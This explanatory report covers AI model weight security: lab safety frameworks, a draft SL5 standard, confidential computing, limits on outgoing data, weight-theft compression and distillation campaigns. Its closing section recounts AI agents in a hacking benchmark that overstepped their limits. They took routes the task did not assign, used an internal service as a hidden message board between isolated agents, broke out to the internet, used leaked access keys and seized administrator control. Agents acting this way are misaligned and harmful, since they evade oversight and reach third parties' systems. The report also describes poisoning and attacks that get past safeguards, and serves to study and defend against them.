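Some of the promises also depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous abilities without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI had a similar clause. This may make sense for a single company, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. For the same reason, Anthropic's remark that no frontier developer is secure enough is not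 very reassuring.

These scores describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced with version 3 in February 2026. They also found that companies had weakened some commitments over time without clear justification. In version 2.2, Anthropic clarified that the third safety tier did not cover sophisticated insiders or insiders whom a state had compromised. Its August 2026 report still excluded sophisticated insiders.

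Anthropic and OpenAI scored best overall for their promises, but the December reviews found both companies' actual security lacking. A company can make the best promises in a weak field and still be vulnerable to state hackers. The *Financial Times* story gave no ratings for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, but that is no reason to think they are more secure.

### What outsiders can check

Because a framework only states what a company intends to do, Stelling and colleagues warn that they may have underrated companies with strong security but sparse documents, and overrated companies that promise a lot and don't follow through. They cite xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had led people to expect. They also checked only whether a framework describes a process, so a company could get the same credit for using an auditor with no relevant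 expertise as for using a good one.

Companies' reports on their own practice go further, but outsiders mostly have to take them on trust. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 gives an overview of weight security in less than a page, then lists notable controls. Anthropic admitted more in the longer reports that followed. The blogger thezvi was sceptical of these at first, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* credits Anthropic with revealing a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming.

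Readers can verify little of what these companies report. In one of those admissions, in August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million contractor conversations with its filters for biological weapons switched off, and it had to correct its previous safety report, according to The Next Web. Even a careful reader of the earlier report could not have spotted the error. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the correction, and a company that discloses less will look better because nobody hears about its mistakes.

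AI companies have good reasons not to publish everything about their security. A list of which machines lack monitoring, which suppliers have access and which employees can approve copying the weights would save a spy months of work. Even publishing only an accurate security level for each company could help a state decide which one to attack first.

Secrecy is a weak defence on its own, though. In the 19th century, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Amazon reveals very little by naming its encryption standards, since they are public and their strength doesn't depend on secrecy. Companies could safely publish which class of attacker they aim to stop, when they expect to be able to do so and whether independent testing has confirmed it. They also have a legal reason to be vague, because California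 can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a vague promise is harder to break.

An auditor could review a company's security details in confidence and publish only a verdict, which would avoid most of the danger of disclosing them. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed, only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for outsiders to confirm that their security was sufficient, and each scored 25% for it. Anthropic had planned independent audits but did not require them, while OpenAI required them for "High" models but gave no details for "Critical" ones. None of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

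## What would it take to keep model weights from the most capable states?

In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force released a draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues. It is the most detailed attempt since RAND's 2024 report to work out what SL5, the highest security level, would require. The task force is a nonprofit that brings together government specialists, data-centre operators and security engineers from AI labs.

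The task force wants labs to have the option of moving to SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It isn't asking them to move now. Its main example is a lab that has nearly automated its own AI research. Such a lab would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could accept cutting that model off from the internet.

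Even that timetable may be too slow. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor. If the shorter forecast is right, labs will need SL5 a year or more before they can achieve it.

The draft covers only preparations that take years, mostly involving buildings, chips and staff. A lab can change its password rules in a day, but it can't add a security feature to a chip once the manufacturer has finished the design, and it would struggle to turn an ordinary data centre into a shielded one. It also needs to start building a system for vetting staff before it discovers that its new model is dangerous.

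Thiergart and colleagues built their draft on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures, or *controls*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes it as probably the most comprehensive catalogue of its kind, with over 1,000 controls in 20 families. The draft adds instructions for AI labs to 43 of these controls, from ten families, so organisations that already follow the catalogue can easily see what is new. For ten of the 43, the new instruction is mainly to follow another NIST guide, on supply chains. A lab that met all 43 would still be well short of SL5, because it would also need most of the controls that existing high-security standards require.

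### Rooms, chips and incoming data

Under the draft, every machine with a network connection to protected models must be in a *Red Zone*, a sealed space built to US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms where people handle secrets. Red Zones have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind someone else.

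Some of the controls deal with attacks that few companies have to think about. Working electronics give off faint signals, and a well-equipped spy can extract information from them. The draft therefore calls for shielded cabinets around the machines that run protected models. The shielding has to weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, over a wide range of frequencies. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether labs need that much. Few commercial builders are likely to have experience with such shielding, since data-centre standards rarely recommend sufficient protection against these leaks outside classified sites, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*.

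Links between a lab's sites need two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers. If one supplier's product has a flaw or a deliberate backdoor, the other device still protects the data. Two devices help much less if both rely on the same cipher and someone breaks it. That risk is more pressing now that US officials think AI companies have found ways to break some widely used encryption. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether any number of such devices can secure a long-distance link against a state.

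An attacker who can alter a chip in the factory can get around every other protection. The draft requires anti-tampering measures throughout design and manufacture, and labs have to test a sample of their *accelerators*, the specialised processors that train and run AI models, before accepting them. But a sample can miss a small number of altered chips. If a state had tampered with ten chips in a delivery of 10,000 and the lab tested 100 at random, the sample would include an altered chip only about 10% of the time. Even if it did, the test would have to recognise the alteration, which is harder than checking that the advertised security features work.

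Incoming data is the least solved problem of the four. A state could plant documents or code on the internet that would corrupt a model trained on them. The draft requires labs to hold all outside data in a physically separate area until it passes automated screening, with people reviewing anything flagged. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and training sets are far too large for people to read in full.

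### Fewer copies and fewer people

The simplest way to make weights harder to steal is to keep fewer copies and let fewer people near them. The draft does this with *Weight Enclaves*, which are isolated parts of a network that has no connection to the outside world. An enclave holds only the weights and the systems that need direct access to them, such as those that train and run the model. Each enclave must fit inside one building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly.

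Inside an enclave, machines run only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers experiment elsewhere on the closed network, where untested code runs in confined environments, and send finished code into the enclave. This protects against an intruder or employee who wants to run a small program that copies the weights. But it is probably one of the controls that slow research the most, because AI researchers normally write a few lines of code, look at the result and change them, many times a day.

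The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and at least two of them must be there at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights also need approval from two people, at least one of them at the highest level. The lab can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone.

Two-person approval is meant to stop an employee whom a foreign agency has bribed, blackmailed or planted. If one in a hundred people with access works for such an agency, the chance that two picked at random both do is about one in 10,000. The real protection is weaker, because an agency that has recruited one person will look for a second who works the same shifts. Rotating the pairs makes that harder. An intruder who has taken over both people's accounts doesn't need to recruit anyone, so the approvals should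 depend on something harder to steal than a password.

These measures need no new technology, and NIST already lists two-person approval as a standard control. Their main drawbacks are delay and the salaries of enough trusted people to approve urgent work at night. They don't stop an attack that bypasses the approval system, such as reading the weights from a machine's memory while the model is running.

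### Encryption while the model runs

Labs can encrypt weights on a disk or on their way across a network. To use them, though, a processor has to decrypt them, and then anyone who controls the computer may be able to read them from memory. *Confidential computing* narrows this gap by using a protected area of the processor that the rest of the computer can't look into. In an ideal system, it would work like this:

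1. When the accelerator starts, it records exactly which software it has loaded.
2. It signs that record with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The computer that holds the decryption key for the weights checks the signature and the record. This check is called *attestation*.
4. If everything matches, it sends the key to the accelerator over an encrypted connection.
5. The accelerator decrypts the weights inside its protected area and runs the model there.
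6. It encrypts the results before any other part of the computer can see them.

An intruder who had taken over the rest of the machine would then see only encrypted data. So would a dishonest administrator at the cloud company that owns the machine, which matters because labs often run their models on other companies' computers.

The technology is on sale, and participants in the study by Gekker and colleagues ranked its use in AI as the fourth most important priority in the field. Microsoft is working on it with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic. Most of this work concerns running finished models, although training runs handle equally valuable material. Gekker and colleagues describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and everyday use. For example, labs still have to work out how to manage keys at scale and how to investigate an incident when they can't look inside the protected area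 themselves. It is also unclear how much the protection would slow down a large AI system, since the field lacks thorough measurements.

Commercial products also fall short of SL5. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the protections on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators partly depend on the computer's main processor, so a weakness there could undermine them. Manufacturers don't promise protection against physical attacks on the chip, which a state with an agent in the building might carry out.

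Even if an accelerator can perform only operations that the lab has approved, an intruder might be able to combine them in a sequence that leaks data. Researchers have proposed chips that also check the order of operations. Labs could instead approve only large blocks of work that they have verified as a whole. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether either approach is practical for normal AI workloads. If labs want better chips by 2028, they have to persuade manufacturers while the designs can still change.

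### A sealed module for the weights

Confidential computing adds protection to general-purpose machines, which depend on dozens of components that might have flaws. A *secure weight module* would instead be a purpose-built device that holds the weights and does all the computing inside a tamper-resistant case. It would have no operating system and would accept only a few fixed commands, such as "answer this question", none of which could read out the weights.

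Banks and other companies already use small devices of this kind to protect cryptographic keys. The module would be much harder to build, because it would need the computing power of a full AI accelerator. Gekker and colleagues sketch a design in which the weights go into memory that the device can write only once. Questions and answers use a separate area, and the only connections between the two are fixed paths that can't carry weights out. A separate monitor watches for operations that shouldn't happen, and the device can erase its secrets if someone tries to open it.

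Nobody has built such a module for frontier models, and Gekker and colleagues think it is probably several years from production. They cite estimates from leading firms that the tamper resistance alone would take 18 months to four years. They suggest aiming for a performance loss of less than 10%, but no one has measured the actual loss. A device with a fixed set of operations might also be poorly suited to the next model, so the lab could end up designing its models around its security hardware.

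An attacker can learn from the answers that even a perfect module would give. Gekker and colleagues call for research on how much information an AI system's answers reveal, comparable to the decades of work behind the devices that protect cryptographic keys. Until someone does that research, a sealed module can prevent a thief from copying the file and still let a patient customer use the answers to imitate the model.

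### Limiting what can leave

All these measures might fail, so the draft includes one that should work even if an intruder has reached the weights and nobody has noticed. Hardware at the edge of each Weight Enclave limits how much data can leave per second, and no software can raise the limit. The minimum time needed to leak a model is then easy to work out:

time to leak = model size ÷ permitted rate

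Thiergart and colleagues don't set a data rate, because the right one depends on the model and the threat. At 100 kilobytes a second, or roughly 17,000 English words, a one-terabyte model would take about 116 days to leak. If a thief could first compress the model to a sixteenth of its size, the leak would take about a week.

| Permitted rate | One terabyte | The same model, shrunk sixteenfold |
|---|---|---|
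| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 17 hours |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 7 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years | 72 days |
| 1 kilobyte a second | 32 years | 2 years |

These times are for a thief who steals from a single enclave and can use the whole permitted flow, which is the safe assumption for a defender. If a lab keeps copies in four enclaves and the thief gets into all of them, the combined limit is four times as high and the time falls to a quarter.

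Extra time helps mainly if the lab uses it to catch the thief. If its security team has a 1% chance of noticing the leak on any given day, it will catch a 116-day leak about 69% of the time and a one-week leak only about 7% of the time. With a 0.1% daily chance, it will miss the 116-day leak nearly 90% of the time. A lab that detects leaks poorly therefore needs a limit so low that the model would be obsolete before the thief had all of it.

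Defenders therefore need to know how far a thief could shrink a model. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested this on small, freely available models in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. People who compress models for everyday use need them to run efficiently. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later, which makes much stronger compression worthwhile.

The best-supported result is for sixteenfold compression, where a model with 1.5 billion weights scored 56.5% on a standard multiple-choice test before compression and 54.9% after compression and repair. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell much further, from 70.5% to 48.5%, at roughly tenfold compression. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers put much less training into repairing the larger model. The study also mentions compression of 100 times or more, but for that the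 researchers measured only how closely a 70-billion-weight model's compressed numbers matched the originals. They didn't test whether the model could still do anything useful.

Nobody has published such a test on a frontier model, so sixteenfold compression is a sensible planning assumption for a defender but not an established fact. The figure also applies to weights in a common 16-bit format. Companies often run models in formats two or four times smaller, which a thief couldn't compress as much further. If the terabyte in the example were already four times smaller than the 16-bit version, the compressed copy would take about a month to leak instead of a week.

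Brown and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to steal a model about the size of GPT-4 from a public service by hiding the data in ordinary answers. Under their highest assumptions about the thief's access, a service that produces text and images would leak the full model in about four months and a compressed one in under four days. The compressed model would be 32 times smaller, which would probably damage it noticeably, since the 1.5-billion-weight model fell to 48.4% at about 28-fold compression. The type of output made an even bigger difference than compression. On the same assumptions, a text-only service would take more than 16 years to leak the full model. A lab could therefore gain a lot by generating images and speech on machines separate from those holding its main model.

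The researchers tested three defences:

- They trained a model so that its weights would be harder to compress. This raised the cost of compression by 3 to 10%. If that means a file 3 to 10% larger, it would add less than a day to the one-week leak.
- They changed the weights at intervals without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. They also found a way to undo this. It worked cheaply on one layer of a model, but rebuilding a whole model looked much harder, so the defence may at least cause delay.
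- They hid a watermark in the weights that recorded where and when a particular copy was in use. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and it survived ordinary further training. They didn't test whether someone could remove it on purpose.

Brown and colleagues consider the watermark the most promising because it is cheap and works fairly well. But it can't prevent a theft, and it only helps if someone can examine the stolen copy. Investigators might get that chance if a criminal sold the weights, but not if a spy agency ran them in its own data centre.

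An outbound limit is technically simple and much cheaper than a new kind of chip, but it has two large gaps. It doesn't protect secrets as small as a short program, and it doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. The draft requires labs to use encrypted drives for transfers that exceed the limit, so people carrying drives would be a normal sight. The lab would depend on guards and two-person rules to distinguish authorized transfers from theft.

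The limit could also change how labs train models. Companies increasingly want to spread a training run over several distant data centres, which have to exchange a lot of data. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such runs may be infeasible under their rules, or may require something like a daily exchange of drives.

Selling access to the model would be even harder. Brown and colleagues assumed 100 million daily users, each receiving about ten pages of text. That comes to three terabytes a day, which is nearly the size of the model and almost 350 times what a limit of 100 kilobytes a second allows. The draft avoids the problem by allowing no public services on the SL5 network. In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft came out, Thiergart (2025) left open whether a lab could continue running models for users at SL5. For now, SL5 looks like a way to protect a model that a lab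 keeps to itself. A company that wanted to sell access to the same model would have to protect the public copy less well, and a thief would target that copy.

### Could a company do this alone?

Gekker and colleagues estimate that labs could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two or three years with private investment. They think SL5 would take at least five years and would need active support from national security agencies. Counting from early 2026, that means 2031 at the earliest, at least two years after the task force's target.

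The best argument for government help is that a company couldn't otherwise find out whether its defences worked. The NSA and the CIA could imitate a state's top-priority operation much better than a hired team. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes that the agencies attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical break-ins and real insider credentials.

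Governments can also vet people in ways that companies can't. A security clearance investigation looks into someone's debts, foreign contacts and travel, and lying to the investigators can be a crime. A private employer can use only what it may lawfully ask and look up, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor staff after hiring them. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5.

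The claim that companies need a government to build the facilities is less convincing. Gekker and colleagues write that private companies can't achieve the necessary physical isolation on their own, but the draft standard describes how a company could build an isolated network in sealed rooms certified by its own chief security officer. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this officer's approval may not provide much assurance. With enough money, a company could probably build most of an SL5 facility by itself, but it would have much more trouble proving that the facility was secure.

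Money is a separate reason for governments to get involved. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the nonprofit Palisade Research and used to work on Anthropic's security team, guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but stressed that the figure was rough. If only one company paid for SL5, it would fall behind its competitors. It would also bear the whole cost while most of the benefit went to other people. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state planting a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, which wouldn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime.

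Nevo is a senior author of both RAND's study and the paper by Gekker and colleagues, so the agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation. Some authors also have a commercial interest in security testing. Neither fact makes the argument wrong, and the point about incentives holds regardless.

One risk of government help is that governments get hacked too. Ladish recalled that Chinese state hackers stole 22 million US government personnel records, including material from the SF-86, the form on which security clearance applicants disclose the kinds of things a blackmailer would want to know. The draft standard would have labs collect a "Private SF-86" from staff at every sensitivity level. That might help a lab notice that an employee is vulnerable, but it would also create a file of AI researchers' weaknesses that a foreign agency would badly want. The lab or government holding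 that file would need to protect it almost as well as the weights.

Government procedures could also do a lot of damage to research. Thiergart said in 2025 that US clearances are too slow for the AI industry, that strict separation of information between teams would reduce productivity too much, and that engineers won't want to move to remote sites. Many of the labs' technical staff aren't US citizens, and a citizenship rule that forced them out might make a lab more secure but would make its research less valuable.

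The most serious risk is that the government would gain control over the models it was helping to protect. Nevo proposes that the government own the SL5 data centres and that public-private partnerships operate them. A lab that kept its best model there would depend on the government's restraint, because almost none of the measures in the draft would stop a government that controlled the building, the guards and the vetting. Government testing, threat briefings and help with vetting would carry less of this risk if the company kept its own buildings and the keys to the weights.

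## Is guarding the weights worth it when models can be copied or downloaded?

SL5 would take years and tens of billions of dollars, and a sceptic can fairly ask what that would protect. Chinese companies already seem to copy much of what American models can do by asking them questions. Anyone can download a model about as good as the best closed model of a few months ago. Employees also carry the ideas behind the next model in their heads when they leave work. If a rival can get this much without breaking in, securing the weights looks like a very expensive way to protect something the rival doesn't need.

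All of this is at least partly true. How much it weakens the case for guarding weights depends on what a rival would still lack.

### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer trains a second model on a strong model's answers. The second model has its own weights, which training adjusts until its answers resemble the strong model's. Labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but the practice is disputed when a company distils a competitor's model without permission.

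On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. MeriTalk lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They think the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

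Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) came out two days later and covers seven labs. It leaves out StepFun and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime. For five of the seven, Anthropic gives the number of exchanges it observed:

| Lab | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
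| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The averages assume that "May to July" means all 92 days. DeepSeek's total is less than a tenth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was more than half of Alibaba's. The campaigns seem to have grown quickly. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) put the total for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax at 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. At its average rate, Alibaba would have reached that total in ten days.

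Anthropic is well placed to count its own traffic, but working out who is behind a fake account is harder, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The agencies' warning broadly supports Anthropic's account, though the agencies may have relied partly on data from AI companies. China's embassy called a similar White House accusation in April “pure slander”, according to PC Gamer.

It is also unclear how good the copies are. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the White House memo claimed only that foreign companies could release products that appear comparable “on select benchmarks”. Anthropic's own research gives the sceptic more support, because distillation brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than these labs had collected. A distilled model could even help with dangerous work in biology or hacking when the answers it was trained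 on contained little about either.

Still, a distiller can learn only from models that a company offers to customers, and only from the answers those models give. Before Zhipu released its model GLM-5.3, it tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable. According to Anthropic, its safeguards interfered so much that Zhipu gave up and switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model, whose safeguards Zhipu considered weaker. A thief with Fable's weights would have had no filters to get past. Safeguards also don't carry over to a distilled model, so it may be easier to misuse than the original.

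A company can also fight distillation while it is happening, with mixed results. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the US government's plan would frighten China's labs. But unlike a thief who already has the weights, a distiller has to keep coming back for more answers, and each visit gives the company another chance to stop it.

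### Waiting for a download

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with the best closed models on sale. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a closed model first matched its score on a broad index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

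Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows each day until a better open-weight model appears, so an average is more useful than a single measurement. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months.

The gap is wider on some tests. Barry looks specifically at hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka's figures also count from the day a closed model went on sale. Labs may have had equally good private models earlier, which would make the gap to the best model in existence longer.

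A few months can make a big difference to what a model can do. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe a July 2026 test of Kimi K3, which Raschka puts at 95 days behind on release. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart gave it 41 recent flaws in a browser component. It achieved the most severe kind of break-in with none of them, while the best closed models averaged 20. On a simulated company network, it got all the way through once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' external safeguards, so a thief would have got the full result, but ordinary customers would have got less.

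A lead over downloadable models is worth most if defenders use it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited it to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within five months, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests. If a state had stolen Mythos Preview in April, it could have looked for the same flaws at the same time as the defenders.

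Finding a flaw early doesn't help much if the fix arrives late. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, from fixes that hadn't reached users yet.

An attacker can also turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one by getting into networks and staying there after everyone else has an equally good model. And if AI systems do most of a lab's research, a few months' lead might grow. For most other purposes, such a lead matters much less. A state that wants a model for translation or office work can wait for an open-weight one. Leaking a one-terabyte model at 100 kilobytes a second takes about as long as open-weight models take on average to catch up, so a thief who started on the day of the model's release would often end up with a model no better than those available for free.

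The sceptic's points about distillation and downloads also overlap. Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu publish open-weight models, and Anthropic accuses all four of distilling Claude. If Anthropic is right, the gap is small partly because of distillation, and better defences against distillation would widen it.

### Ideas are harder to guard than files

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term *algorithmic insights* for the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as new ways to train a model, improve it after its main training or run it faster. Some take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, while others fit into a couple of sentences and can be just as valuable. The central idea of the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, is simple enough that an eavesdropper could have learned it from a phone call.

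A lab can keep its weights on a few guarded machines, but an insight may exist at once in code, documents, chat messages, slides and dozens of people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts about how an attacker might get hold of one. Six of the 44 methods they list are not in RAND's study of weights, and most of those involve watching people or getting them to talk, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder or drawing out an employee in conversation. The experts thought that even amateurs could use some of the 44, including getting information from former employees.

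The framework grades protection in five *insight security levels*, ISL1 to ISL5, which match RAND's five classes of attacker. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. At ISL3, a lab formally classifies its information, divides its network and runs an insider-threat programme. At ISL4 and ISL5, it may have to put teams in isolated facilities, vet staff to government standards and restrict researchers' travel and communication.

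The main principle is *compartmentalisation*, meaning people learn only what they need for their own part of the work. This can greatly hinder research, where the solution to one team's problem may come from someone on another team. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and productivity to be greater for insights than for weights, because the restrictions affect everyone's daily work rather than access to one file.

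The sceptic is right that labs can't guard their insights as securely as their weights. A lab might reasonably accept that and, to use an example from the framework, protect its weights at level 4 but its insights only at level 2. But a lab that wants to protect its insights has to protect its weights too, because anyone who has the weights can work out some of the insights that went into the model.

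Stolen weights are useful straight away, but a stolen training method is useful only to a thief with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. For that thief, the method may be more useful in the long run because it can improve later models too.

### What a thief could do with few chips

China has far fewer chips than the United States. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the US since 2022 and about 10% to China.

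Stolen ideas could make up for some of China's disadvantage in chips. If every eight months better algorithms halve the computing power a model needs, offsetting a sevenfold disadvantage would take nearly two years of algorithmic progress. This comparison is rough, because neither country puts all its chips into one model, but it suggests that stealing ideas a few months ahead of China's own wouldn't close the gap.

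A shortage of chips would reduce what China could gain from stealing weights, because serving a model to millions of people, or running thousands of copies to do research, takes a great deal of computing power. Hacking takes much less, as the $1,000 attacks on Firefox show. Stolen weights have also already been through the expensive training, whereas a company that distils a model or steals a training method still has to do its own. A state short of chips therefore has more reason than a state with plenty to prefer stolen weights to these alternatives.

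Attackers have less reason than they used to for stealing a model to escape its safeguards, now that anyone can download a capable hacking model and get past its safeguards. But nobody can download or distil a lab's best unreleased model. Expensive protection makes most sense for a model that is well ahead of everything downloadable, and less sense as open-weight models catch up. A lab could keep its newest model under the strictest rules and relax them later, though it would first have to consider which of its methods the old weights might reveal.

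### What secrecy costs other people

In June 2026, the US government required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that countries without a frontier lab should protect themselves against such cutoffs, partly by using open-weight models, which nobody abroad can switch off once a country has downloaded them.

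Open models also reach people whom companies may have little reason to serve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal.

These are good reasons not to ban open-weight models, but much weaker reasons to leave closed models badly guarded. Washington considered a ban in 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. A company that locks up its own weights doesn't stop anyone else from publishing theirs. Theft by a spy agency doesn't spread power widely, since it gives the model to one more government, which will probably keep it secret. People who want everyone to have these models should ask the labs to publish them. They would then have to answer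 the objection that criminals would get the models too.

Secrecy does more harm when it extends from weights to ideas. If labs stop publishing their methods, including those for making models safer, outside scientists can't check them or build on them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights labs should share. Better security also helps whoever is ahead stay ahead, which is dangerous if that company or government would abuse its position.

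### Checking that countries keep an agreement

If the US and China agreed not to run their most capable models without certain safeguards, inspectors would have to know about every running copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests, as one promising approach, preventing the weights from leaving a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. But if someone might already have copied the weights, inspectors could monitor the data centre perfectly and still miss a copy running elsewhere. The paper lists securing weights among the work that has to start early.

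Some of the same hardware could serve both purposes. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips, for example 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow connection to the outside. Such a group could still answer questions in text, which takes little data, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run spread over many sites, which takes far more. A limit on outgoing data also slows down anyone trying to steal the weights.

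Scher and Thiergart also suggest that the US might not need an agreement, at least in the short term, if export controls on chips and very strong weight security preserved its lead. It could then regulate frontier AI at home without worrying that someone else would build it abroad. That looks less realistic than it did in 2024, because a Chinese open-weight model is three months behind the best American model on sale. But an agreement couldn't recall weights that a company had already published, and it would bring foreign inspectors into the buildings that a lab most wants to protect from foreign spies.

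## What happened when AI agents broke into real organisations?

Several times in 2026, AI models being tested gained access to other people's computers. Guarding a model's weights doesn't prevent this, because it only keeps people from getting at the model. The best-documented case began with an OpenAI test of hacking ability.

### What OpenAI was testing

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks based on real software flaws. In each task, an agent gets a program, a description of a flaw in it and an input that triggers the flaw. It has to turn these into a working attack and prove that it works by retrieving a secret code, called a *flag*, that it shouldn't be able to reach.

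*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) had reported results for earlier models in May, two months before the break-in. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped write the paper. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, including 90 (43%) through a flaw other than the assigned one. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, including 69 (31%) that way. Usually the agent had come across a more useful flaw close to the assigned one. More rarely, it judged the assigned flaw useless and searched the program for new ones.

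The results showed that an agent often takes another route to the flag if it finds one. They didn't predict a break-in at another company, because these agents were not escaping from anything. Wang and colleagues also warned that some of the tasks might be impossible, which proved very important.

In tests with OpenAI's normal safety filters on, GPT-5.5 could not take a single action in 88.2% of cases and made no progress towards an attack in the rest. OpenAI ran its July tests without these filters because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The July tests also lacked the standing instructions that tell OpenAI's commercial agents to stay within bounds, and the second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they did not run on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and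 the road ahead* (2026).

The sandboxes had no direct internet connection. Agents could install software through an internal service called Artifactory, which had internet access to fetch it. An agent that took control of Artifactory could therefore reach the internet.

### Warnings in May and June

On 12 May, an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed. It left a note in Artifactory asking whether other agents had it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, turning the service into a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart.

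By 26 May, agents had found a flaw in Artifactory that let them reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. Also on 26 May, agents in another workload found six exposed access keys belonging to Hugging Face users and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July break-in.

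One month later, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to agents that were using the service as a message board and a way through the network. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. The test continued for another week, until the agents' traffic took the service down on 4 July.

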